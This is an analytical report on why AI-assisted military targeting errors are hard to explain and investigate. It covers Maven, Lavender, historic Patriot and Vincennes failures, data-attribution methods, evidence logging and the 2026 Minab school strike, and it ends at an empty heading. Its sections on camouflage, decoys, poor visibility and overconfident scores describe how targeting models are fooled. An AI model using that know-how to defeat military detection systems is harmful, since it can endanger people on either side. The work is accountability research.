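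Witnesses at a hearing of the US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A person can approve a target without the time or information to check it. An explanation supplies some of that information but takes time to read.

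Commanders who favour these systems argue that AI saves time. According to DefenseScoop, Cooper said in March 2026 that AI can turn hours or days of work into seconds, and that humans will always make the final decision. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts. Software that processes all of it could find the one report that describes a building as a school. Whether this makes strikes more accurate depends on whether commanders use the saved time to check the same number of targets more carefully or to strike more of them.

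### Volume

Maven's appeal is partly that it needs a smaller staff, but a smaller staff can review fewer targets in parallel. At 1,000 targets a day, a cell of 20 people working 12-hour shifts has about 14 minutes of staff time per target. The 2,000 people whose performance such a cell matched would have had 24 hours of staff time per target. If reading and checking one explanation takes five minutes, 1,000 of them take 83 hours, which is full-time work for seven of the 20 people.

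Staff under this load tend to check a sample of targets instead of each one. According to Ynetnews, an Israeli intelligence unit examined a random sample of Lavender's outputs and concluded that the system was 90% accurate, and the military then approved its extensive use. At that rate, about 1,000 of every 10,000 people it marked would be errors, and checking a sample can't identify them all. An Israeli intelligence officer cited in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* said it was "not feasible at all" to have a human review every AI-generated target.

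Explanations could still help with large numbers of targets if software sorted them by the reasons for recommending them. If 300 of 1,000 recommendations depended mainly on entries from the same old database, one officer could hold all 300 until somebody had updated the entries, which would be a better use of an hour than reading a dozen separate heat maps. But sorting only helps when recommendations share a reason. If the system flagged one bus because of a pipe on its roof, the officer would miss that reason among the other 999 recommendations.

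### Poor sensor data

Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Military Times takes these figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have released newer ones, and the models have probably improved since then. The figures don't separate objects that Maven missed from objects it misclassified, and there is no figure for human analysts in bad weather.

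Fog and darkness remove the details that a person would use to judge an explanation. If a model mistakes the luggage rack on a bus for a launch tube, a saliency map might mark the roof in red. In a clear picture, the operator can look at the marked area and see the rack. In fog, the same red patch covers a grey smear. The map may be perfectly faithful to the model, but the operator can't see the object well enough to tell whether the model is wrong.

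Haze can also cause an error by hiding the windows of the bus, which might have lowered the score for "missile launcher" if the system had detected them. A heat map doesn't show the missing windows, just as it wouldn't show the friend-or-foe signal that the Patriot battery never received.

In these conditions, a plain statement about reliability may be more useful than a heat map. If the screen shows "Visibility poor; in tests, this model was right on 3 of 10 such pictures," the operator knows to look for another source, such as radar, which works through cloud. The software can display such a warning only if testers recorded the weather when they measured the model's accuracy.

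### Camouflage and deception

Ihor Matviyuk, director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. An explanation normally accompanies an output, but when a detector misses a well-hidden launcher, there is no output to explain. The operator sees no box and has no reason to ask for an explanation. D-RISE can explain a missed object, but only after someone who knows where it is draws a box around it.

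Decoys cause a different problem. If an enemy builds a launcher out of plywood, the heat map will highlight the plywood tube just as it would highlight a real one. The map correctly shows what the model used, but not that someone put the tube there to be seen. Ratios like those in the walled compound example show which features help tell real launchers from decoys. If 90% of real launchers and 90% of decoys have a visible tube, the ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the tube doesn't help. If 80% of real launchers but only 10% of decoys have a warm engine, a warm engine has a ratio of 8. An operator who suspects a decoy therefore needs evidence that is hard to fake, and an enemy can fake even a warm engine by putting a heater in the decoy.

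Like every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times, Aero Center leaves the final strike decision to an operator. Matviyuk's reason is to avoid hitting civilians. The company is still working to reduce the operator's role, and Matviyuk considers autonomous targeting effective in massive offensives against uncamouflaged targets. Leaving the decision to an operator offers less protection against a good decoy, which is likely to fool the operator too.

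Some weapons already operate without this safeguard. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists the documents submitted for the September hearing. One is a New York Times article from August 2026 about a drone that killed three Ukrainians and, according to the headline, "Was Guided Entirely by A.I."

### Confident explanations of unfamiliar objects

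Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. War produces it constantly, as forces move from desert to city, seasons change and civilians put vehicles and buildings to new uses. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy brief, warns that AI systems don't behave predictably outside the conditions they were trained for. It raises particular concerns about plans to extend autonomous targeting from air defence to ground operations and cities, though it accepts there is a serious case for AI-enabled autonomy. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) also lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the new risks of autonomous weapons that use AI.

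A network can give a high confidence score to a kind of object that wasn't in its training data, because softmax divides a score of 1 among only the classes it was trained on. Suppose those classes are "missile launcher", "fuel lorry" and "bus", and a drone photographs a truck-mounted rig for drilling water wells. The network's totals for the three classes are 3, −1 and −1, which softmax converts to a score of 0.96 for "missile launcher". A picture with totals of 9, 5 and 5 gets the same score, because softmax depends only on the differences between the totals. The operator can't tell from the 0.96 that the evidence for all three classes was much weaker in the picture of the rig.

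Unusual brightness can raise the score further. If a network only multiplies, adds, and replaces negative totals with zero, doubling every pixel value doubles every final total. When the totals go from 2, 0 and 0 to 4, 0 and 0, the score for "missile launcher" rises from 0.79 to 0.96, although the brighter picture contains no new evidence of a launcher. Real networks also add constants and usually rescale the picture first. These steps change the size of the effect but don't guarantee that unfamiliar pictures get low scores.

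An attribution method then explains the 0.96 like any other score. The map highlights the rig's drilling mast and looks as definite as a map of a real launcher. It may also be faithful. In the training pictures, a long tube on a truck was always a launcher, because none showed a drilling rig. Distribution shift removes this reason to treat the tube as evidence.

An experimental targeting system that the US Air Force tried in 2021 was about 25% accurate in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. Military Times quotes Daniel Simpson, then a major general, calling it "confidently wrong" and blaming the training data instead of the algorithm. That is only partly fair, because poor training data can explain the wrong labels, but the confidence scores also failed to warn users that the labels were wrong.

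### Calibration and warnings

A model's scores are calibrated if, among all the outputs with a score of 0.9, about 90% are right. Developers often improve calibration by dividing the totals by a constant T before applying softmax:

score(k) = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + …)

They choose the T that makes the scores fit best on labelled pictures the model hasn't trained on. The bus in the first example had totals of 4, 2 and 1 and a score of 0.84 for "missile launcher". With T = 2, the score is 0.63, which is below the threshold of 0.8, so the software no longer draws a box around the bus. It would also stop drawing boxes around real launchers with the same totals. T is only right for conditions like those in the labelled pictures, so a value chosen in the desert may leave the model overconfident in snow.

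Software can detect unfamiliar input by measuring how much a new picture differs from the training pictures. One way is to store the values that a late layer of the network computes for each training picture, then find the distance from the new picture's values to the nearest stored ones. The software warns the operator if that distance is greater than it is for 99% of familiar test pictures. Another way is to train several copies of the model from different random starting weights and compare their scores. If they give the drilling rig scores of 0.96, 0.55 and 0.30 for "missile launcher", the disagreement suggests that the training data were not enough to determine the right label. Running three copies takes three times as much computing as running one.

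A warning can replace "missile launcher, 0.96" on the operator's screen with "unfamiliar vehicle, closest match missile launcher". This removes some of the false certainty and gives the operator a reason to look again. But a threshold that lets 99% of familiar vehicles pass without a warning still produces about 100 needless warnings for every 10,000 of them, and operators who see many false warnings may start to ignore them. The method can also miss the rig if the network's late layers represent it much like a launcher.

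Neither calibration nor a warning will detect that the meaning of a familiar image has changed. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a hypothetical site that resembles hostile sites but that civilians now use for logistics. It would look entirely familiar to the model. Preece and Cerutti suggest a partial remedy, "tellability", which lets people give the machine information it lacks. A local expert could enter that civilians now run the site, but this works only if the expert knows about the change and the system uses the entry in its next recommendation.

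### Lost connections and small computers

An operator with a working link can compare a drone's picture with satellite images, intercepted calls and the current no-strike list. The drone loses these sources when the link fails. Andreas Hellander, who runs the battlefield AI company Scaleout, explains in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity* that a disconnected device in the company's system keeps running the last approved model and stores its detections until the link returns. Depending on the mission, a drone may continue a limited task, return, hold its position or land. Hellander says that targeting based on a partial or outdated picture is risky.

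An explanation computed on a disconnected drone can only cover the information on board. It might show that a building's roof raised its target score, but not that headquarters added the building to the no-strike list ten minutes after the link failed.

A weak radio link can deliver a system's conclusion without the evidence for it. Suppose the radio carries 100,000 bits per second. A label and a score fit into 100 bytes and arrive in less than a hundredth of a second, while a two-megabyte picture takes 160 seconds. The operator may therefore have to decide from "missile launcher, 0.84", without the photograph in which a person would have recognised a bus. If the link can carry only one small extra item, a cropped picture of the vehicle would probably help more than a heat map.

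Small onboard computers also limit explanations. Hellander in TechRadar names power, heat and weight among the hardest constraints, and says every processor uses energy that propulsion, sensing and communications also need. If the recognition model takes 50 milliseconds per picture on the drone, a D-RISE map with 5,000 masks takes 250 seconds. A drone flying at 20 metres per second would travel five kilometres in that time, and the processor couldn't be used to look for anything else. A gradient map is much quicker, but the computer has to keep the network's intermediate results in memory, and a chip built only to run finished models may be unable to calculate the map.

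The drone can instead save the picture, the scores and the model version, and a computer on the ground can produce the explanation later. This later explanation helps developers and investigators but comes too late for the operator. If the drone is itself the weapon, the impact destroys any data it hasn't transmitted.

Models can also change in the field. Hellander describes how a site can retrain a model on its own data, run the new version alongside the old one and put it into service once an operator approves it. Two drones of the same type may then run models with different weights, so an explanation computed with one drone's model may be wrong for the other.

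### Missing ground truth after a strike

People can't explain an error until they notice it. In a test, the testers know what each vehicle is, so they can tell when the software mislabels one. After a strike, the vehicle is wreckage, often in territory that the attacker can't enter. If the software labeled it a launcher, video of the explosion confirms that the missile hit the vehicle, but not that the label was correct. The explanation saved with the output doesn't confirm that either.

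Finding out what a strike hit takes investigators, and early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the team that assesses civilian casualties at Central Command from ten people to one, according to a Politico report cited by Military Times. If 50 of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong object and a small team can establish the truth at 20 randomly chosen sites, the chance that it finds no errors is about 0.95²⁰, or 36%. In practice, the sites wouldn't be a random sample, because investigators learn most about places that journalists can reach or where survivors can publish photographs.

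Without ground truth, broad claims about accuracy are hard to test as well. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths doesn't prove that identification became worse, since it could also result from more strikes or larger bombs. Lavender's 90% figure is also uncertain, because it depends on how the checkers established who each person in the sample was. If they used the same phone records as the system, they measured only whether they agreed with it.

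Missing ground truth can also make later errors more likely. Developers need new labelled pictures to correct a model for changed conditions, and past strikes are an obvious source. If the records count uninvestigated targets as correctly identified, a bus that the software mistook for a missile launcher enters the training set labelled as a launcher, and the next model learns to give similar buses a higher launcher score.

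## What do investigators need to reconstruct an error after a strike?

Investigators traced one fatal failure of a targeting computer to a few instructions in its code. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A battery of Patriots, the air defence system that shot down the British Tornado twelve years later, had failed to track the Scud and never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report from the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, attributes the failure to the way the Patriot's computer handled time.

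### A tenth of a second at Dhahran

When a Patriot's radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be at the next radar pulse. The computer then processed only the echoes from that area, called the range gate, and treated an object inside it as a confirmed Scud.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as 1/3 does in decimal, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, works out that the computer used

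0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰) = 0.0999999046…

which is too small by about one part in a million. The battery at Dhahran had run for about 100 hours without a restart. Its clock had therefore counted 3,600,000 tenths of a second, and the error had grown to

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 = 0.343 seconds

GAO gives the effect on the range gate:

| Hours since restart | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
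|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a Scud moving at about 2,000 metres per second. At the speed GAO gives elsewhere, 3,750 miles per hour, the last figure would be about 575 metres. Either shift was far more than enough to make the Patriot lose its target, which happened once the gate had shifted by 50%, after about 20 hours.

Skeel noticed that rounding alone can't explain the failure, so an investigator who stopped there would have missed part of the cause. To predict a missile's position, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses. If both times are too small by one part in a million, so is the difference between them, and for pulses one second apart that moves the gate by about two millimetres. The rest of the cause was an incomplete repair. While adapting the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, programmers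 had added a more accurate way of converting the time, but they inserted it in only some of the half-dozen or so places where the program needed it. The computer therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the full 0.34-second error in the result.

GAO's staff checked the Army's account by reading the tracking programs, examining individual machine instructions and redoing the key calculations. With the resulting explanation, investigators can calculate the error after any number of hours. It also shows that a restart, which takes 60 to 90 seconds, corrects the error by setting the clock back to zero. It doesn't establish that the soldiers would have lived if the clock had been right. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that two key documents didn't support the Patriot project manager's claim of success against 70% of Scuds, so a battery that tracked this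 one might still have missed it.

Nobody can give this kind of account of a trained network. The number in the Patriot's code was supposed to equal one tenth, so engineers could check it and see that it was wrong. A single network weight has no such meaning to check it against. Correcting the Patriot's conversion repairs every calculation that uses it, while changing a weight so that one photograph gets the label "bus" also changes the scores of other photographs. The Patriot's error also grew in proportion to its running time, so data from eight hours were enough to predict the error after 100, whereas a network's error rate on buses photographed at noon is a poor guide to its error rate at dusk.

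Ordinary code still surrounds every network, resizing images, converting coordinates and matching timestamps from different sensors. Faults in this code can be as traceable as the one at Dhahran, so it makes sense to rule them out before studying the network.

### Displays, training and procurement

In other accidents the computer did what its designers intended. The Aegis combat system on the USS Vincennes recorded its data on tape. After the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, couriers took the tapes to a Navy laboratory in Virginia under a documented chain of custody. Engineers used them to reconstruct the airliner's path second by second, every button the console operators had pressed, and the information available on their consoles.

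According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the tapes contradicted the crew's memories. The airliner had climbed from 900 feet at first detection to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit, but one crew member had repeatedly reported that it was descending, and three others supported him. The tapes also contradicted the Pentagon's first public account. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had described the aircraft as diving and outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

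It is less clear why the crew believed the aircraft was descending. The investigators called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, and the head of Central Command favoured the explanation that stress had led a man who expected an attack to reject data that didn't fit. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a later explanation, in which the captain asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474, after the computer had reassigned that number to an American jet. The answer, "descending", was true of the jet. Alternatively, crew members may have misread the shrinking distance to the aircraft as its altitude. The tapes can't show which explanation is right, because they recorded what the consoles could display but not what each person read.

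Aegis also relied on people to identify aircraft, as Crowe pointed out when he approved the investigation. Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate what the system did when they write that it correctly identified the airliner as civilian. It measured the altitude correctly, but people had to interpret the measurement.

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding looks for the cause much earlier, in how the software was developed. He argues that military software usually follows a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, contractors design and write the program, and operators test it only near the end, when changes are expensive. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with similar systems, pressed for the Aegis display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. The finished display did not show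 this, so operators had to subtract altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper during combat. By Ding's count, the 153-page investigation report refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

The investigation did consider the design. It noted that the ship's large screens couldn't display altitude, and Crowe recommended looking into a way to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. But this was a suggestion for the future, and the investigation didn't address who had left the indicator out. Ding thinks this is typical, because military operators usually staff boards of inquiry and want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials.

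The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. The Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base. The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder wasn't working, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't indicate. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Patriot crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

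Some of these causes were years old. Ding cites evidence that testers had already found Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that nobody had corrected the fault or included it in operators' training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied".

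Ding recommends involving users from the start of development. The evidence that this prevents accidents is weaker than the evidence that leaving users out contributed to them. Ding's positive example is Kessel Run, a US Air Force software unit whose engineers fixed an overloaded flight-planning program within 12 hours during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Ding acknowledges that this was one operation and that a failure there would have had different consequences. The case studies do show that an investigation limited to the last few minutes before an accident can miss faults that will still be there for the next crew.

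### The evidence for a reconstruction

A system that includes machine learning requires everything those boards of inquiry had, and more. Suppose again that a strike has destroyed a bus that the software labelled "missile launcher". The investigator needs the following:

| Evidence | In the case of the bus | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact weights in use that day | A retrained model may give the bus a different score |
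| Inputs as received | The cropped and compressed picture that reached the network | The camera's original may be sharper and mislead the investigator |
| Settings | The threshold of 0.8, the resizing of pictures, the instructions to any language model | Nobody can tell whether a high score or a low threshold produced the box |
| Screen contents | The box, the zoom level and any warnings | Nobody can tell whether the operator could have noticed the error |
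| Operator's actions | The times of clicks, queries and approval | A careful check looks the same as a reflex |
| Provenance | Where each record came from, when, and who changed it | Old information looks the same as new |

Two versions of a model can have the same name. To tell them apart, a developer can store a cryptographic hash of each, a short string calculated from the file of weights. Changing a single weight changes the string, so an investigator can use it to check whether a file is the model that was running.

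Provenance has to include versions of a record that have since been replaced. If an official corrected a database entry the morning after the strike, the current entry is accurate, but investigators need the earlier version to explain the error.

The timestamps in all these records also have to be synchronized. The Vincennes investigators built a timeline in minutes and seconds because the captain had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat. If a drone's clock and the operator's console differ by 30 seconds, investigators may not be able to tell whether a warning appeared before or after the operator approved the strike.

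### Replay and ablation

To replay an output, an investigator runs the same model on the saved input with the saved settings. If the bus scores 0.84 again, the investigator has probably collected everything that affected the score. If it scores 0.31, the weights, the image compression or something else differs from the original system, and further experiments would test the wrong system.

Ablation means removing one input and running the system again, as the analyst did with the three reports on the walled compound. The Patriot's criteria were written rules, so the Tornado board could conclude without rerunning the system that a reply from the encrypted friend-or-foe signal would have prevented the engagement. With a neural network, investigators have to run the experiment. An ablation might show that the box wouldn't have appeared if the bus's roof had been different, but not whether the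 operator would have approved the strike without the box.

A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely ones, so a replay may produce a different recommendation. Suppose the model recommends a site in only 2% of runs, including the one before the strike. An investigator who repeats the run 100 times has a 13% chance of never seeing the recommendation (0.98¹⁰⁰) and might wrongly suspect that somebody falsified the log. If the recommendation appears once or twice, chance is part of the explanation, and the investigator should ask why the software relied on a single run. Developers can remove most of this uncertainty by saving the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices.

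Even then, rounding can leave small differences. A computer that rounded every result to three significant digits would calculate (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. Processors that divide the work among many units may add numbers in a different order each time. The effect is normally tiny, but when two words have almost equal scores, it can change which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice.

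Updates are a bigger problem for a replay. A newer model may label the bus correctly, which suggests the error is less likely to recur but doesn't explain the strike. The same problem arises if the model is unchanged but searches a live database that somebody has since corrected.

### Tracing an output to training examples

A replay can show that the network reproducibly mistakes the bus for a launcher, but not which training pictures taught it to. Influence methods estimate this. They give each training example i an importance wᵢ, which is 1 if the example is in the training set as normal and 0 if the developer leaves it out. Let f(w) be some measurement of the finished model, such as how far its total for "missile launcher" exceeds its total for "bus". Then

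influence of example i = ∂f/∂wᵢ, calculated with every importance equal to 1

predicted change in f if a set of examples is removed = −(sum of their influences)

The bus had totals of 4 for "missile launcher" and 1 for "bus", so f is 3. If 200 pictures of covered launchers each have an influence of 0.02, removing them all should lower f by 4, to −1, and "bus" would overtake "missile launcher". This is a straight-line estimate, so it becomes less reliable as the change grows.

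It is difficult to calculate a training example's influence without retraining the model for every example. Training is also partly random, so two runs on the same pictures with different starting weights give different networks, and no picture accounts for the difference. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, deal with this by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, then calculating backwards through every step of the training run that produced one particular model.

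Researchers tested the method by removing a random 1% of the training examples, retraining the model, and comparing its penalty on test examples with the method's prediction. For a small image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For a language model with about two billion weights, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that tracing each output to the training data requires a separate backward calculation, which takes about as much computation as training the model. Its method reduces the total by tracing mixtures of outputs and estimating the individual results, which would help a developer with hundreds of errors to examine. An investigator examining a single error, such as a strike on a bus, needs only one calculation, and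 an armed force could surely run that for an image network after a fatal strike. But the developer must have kept the training images, their order, the starting weights and the code. Many standard training routines also need adjusting before training for the method to work, so nobody can apply it with only the finished weights.

Approximations that need less computation can handle larger models. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several on models with up to 110 billion weights, using four high-end processors. They compared the estimates with actual retraining only on models of up to 7 billion weights, with 512 short training texts. On the smallest of these models, one approximation matched the retraining results slightly better than MAGIC did and took less time.

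How well this works for large language models is uncertain. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence estimates in these models can correspond only weakly to the effect of changing the data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers traced a small model's toxic language to its training documents. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%, because scores for whole documents had mixed up toxic passages with common words and odd fragments in harmless text. When the researchers targeted individual words instead, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

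Investigators can also lack some of the training data when several companies built a system. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) traced an AI assistant's answers only to the first stage of training, and did so in models smaller than the assistant. The paper cautions that its results don't explain why the assistant gave one response rather than another. A military investigator would likewise be limited to one stage of training if one company trained the basic model, another adapted it to intelligence reports, and only the second had kept its data.

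Even exact scores don't show why the 200 influential pictures mattered. It could have been the covers on the launchers, the sand underneath or the camera angle. Matlin and colleagues treat any such pattern as a hypothesis until somebody tests it on new data. Here a developer could add pictures of flat-roofed buses, retrain and see whether the error disappears. The scores also cover only pictures in the training set, so they won't directly show that the developers never photographed a bus at dusk.

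### Secret, missing and divided evidence

*Patriot System Performance* (Defense Science Board, 2005) reviewed three incidents from the 2003 war. Patriots shot down the Tornado and an American F/A-18, and an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy system. The board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, wrote that there were often too few data to determine the exact causes. The full report is classified, so outsiders can't tell how much of the uncertainty comes from missing data and how much from omissions in the public summary. The same problem applies to the withheld report on the Minab school.

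Evidence is often split between the two sides. American investigators had the Vincennes' tapes, but they asked for the airliner's flight recorder, the wreckage and the list of the dead through diplomatic channels and didn't get them in time. The Tornado board had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and witness statements from both countries, and it credited the US Army's cooperation for the accuracy of its account. After most strikes, the attacker has the logs, the people attacked have the fragments, the photographs and the knowledge of what the building was, and neither side has much reason to trust the other with its evidence.

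Suppliers hold part of the evidence too. Maven no longer runs Claude, and a customer that reaches a model over a network normally has no copy of the weights. To replay a recommendation from the war's first weeks, investigators would probably need help from a company in dispute with their own government. A contract could prevent this problem by requiring the supplier to keep every version it has deployed and run replays under supervision, or to deposit the weights with a third party. The supplier might object that deposited weights could leak. Supervised replays avoid most of that risk, but unless investigators have the file's hash, they have to trust that the supplier is running the right one.

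Under the laws of war, states are expected to investigate possible violations, but the laws don't specify how, according to an article on evidence and military AI on Just Security, a law and policy website. The article also argues that errors involving AI are more likely to result from collective failures, such as poor training or testing, than from one person's misconduct. If so, investigators looking for a culpable individual may find nobody to blame and leave the fault uncorrected, much as an inquiry into the Vincennes' captain would have overlooked the missing indicator.

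### Recorders and incident reports

The Patriots of 1991 had no built-in data recorder. Portable recorders existed, but American commanders refused to use them because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and on 11 February, two weeks before the Scud hit Dhahran, their recordings showed that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of operation.

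Recorded data revealed the fault before the attack, but according to GAO, the Army didn't work out what the finding implied. If the gate shifts by 20% in eight hours, it shifts by 50% in 20 hours. Army officials didn't do this calculation because they assumed nobody ran a Patriot that long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

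Recording is much easier now. Just Security's article suggests that digital logs and auditable algorithms could make investigations easier than for conventional weapons. Storage is hardly an obstacle to the record-keeping that Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose. If the pictures, reports, scores and screen contents behind one recommendation take up 20 megabytes, 1,000 recommendations a day take up 20 gigabytes, or about 7 terabytes a year. Saving a model with 100 billion weights adds about 200 gigabytes per version, at two bytes per weight. The stronger objections are that an enemy might capture the recordings, that a small drone may be unable to transmit them before impact, and that the armed force being investigated controls what it keeps. Sending a copy to a separate office as soon as a link is available would help with the last problem.

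A recorder preserves only one case, so finding a pattern requires collecting many, including errors that killed nobody. The friend-or-foe system that failed in 2003 had already performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that this had never led to a lasting repair. According to Ding, pilots dreaded flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. Each lock-on was a misidentification with a surviving witness and a known correct answer, which investigators rarely have after a strike. If units documented their errors, as Probasco and colleagues recommend, the reports would capture such cases, but someone outside the unit would also have to read them and be able to order a repair.

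Public collections can't replace this. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Tornado relies on a newspaper article, and journalists seldom see logs. Any reporting scheme also has to define what it counts. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts friendly-fire incidents at 18% of the Patriot's engagements in 2003, and Ding puts them at 25%. The two figures seem to describe the same events. Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, and 2 out of 11 is 18%. Adding the American aircraft's attack on a Patriot battery gives 3 out of 12, or 25%.

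## What did the Minab school strike show about explaining an error?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful of Iran's armed forces, and American records still classified the building as an IRGC facility. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings, so most of the public account of its causes comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists.

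### How the record went out of date

The school building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, while images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base and a separate school entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, describes a commercially available image from 2018 showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

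The school kept some ties to the Guard. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that it was one of more than 30 schools of the same name for families close to the Guard or other state institutions, though it also taught local children. Someone who checked only whether the site was still connected to the Guard might therefore have thought the old classification was right.

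An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an earlier Bloomberg report, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. An official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, whereas Bloomberg mentions only changes to the site.

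The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data were 10 or 20 years old.

Reports differ on the age of the information about Minab. CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the first targets, including the data on the IRGC site, was more than ten years old, while The Decoder cites the New York Times as reporting that the imagery was seven years old. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first and had not reached every fixed one.

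Both could be true if the written record was older than the picture. But if the planners' picture was seven years old, it would date from about 2019, after the play markings had appeared, and a careful viewer could have recognised a school in it. In that case, the picture's age doesn't explain the mistake. Either nobody looked closely at the building, or someone did and trusted the written record more.

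### The last days before the strike

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets. The Minab site was entered into the Maven Smart System under its old classification, and the system's output included it among the targets recommended for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists, including assessing how each target fitted the operation's objectives, from hours to several minutes.

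Several checks could have caught the error at this stage. The Pentagon's target-development software displayed alerts on records that needed re-verification, but senior commanders approved strikes despite them, according to three people who spoke to CNN. Two of the three said the commanders did so for "expediency", Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Target vetting, an optional procedure, tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Nobody has said publicly whether Central Command (Centcom) used it.

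Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that human reviewers would normally have rechecked the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed an anomaly, they could have asked for a computer-vision program to compare new and old satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked. But reviewers who see only the old information have little reason to request the comparison that would show it is outdated.

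The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists did not review the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and planners had also decided not to involve them. Officials told Bloomberg that such reviews were never mandatory but had become routine in recent years. The officials could not tell whether a review would have raised doubts about Minab. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the cuts had also stopped the office's work on updating the Pentagon's no-strike lists, which cover schools, hospitals and other protected sites.

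### The strike and the deaths

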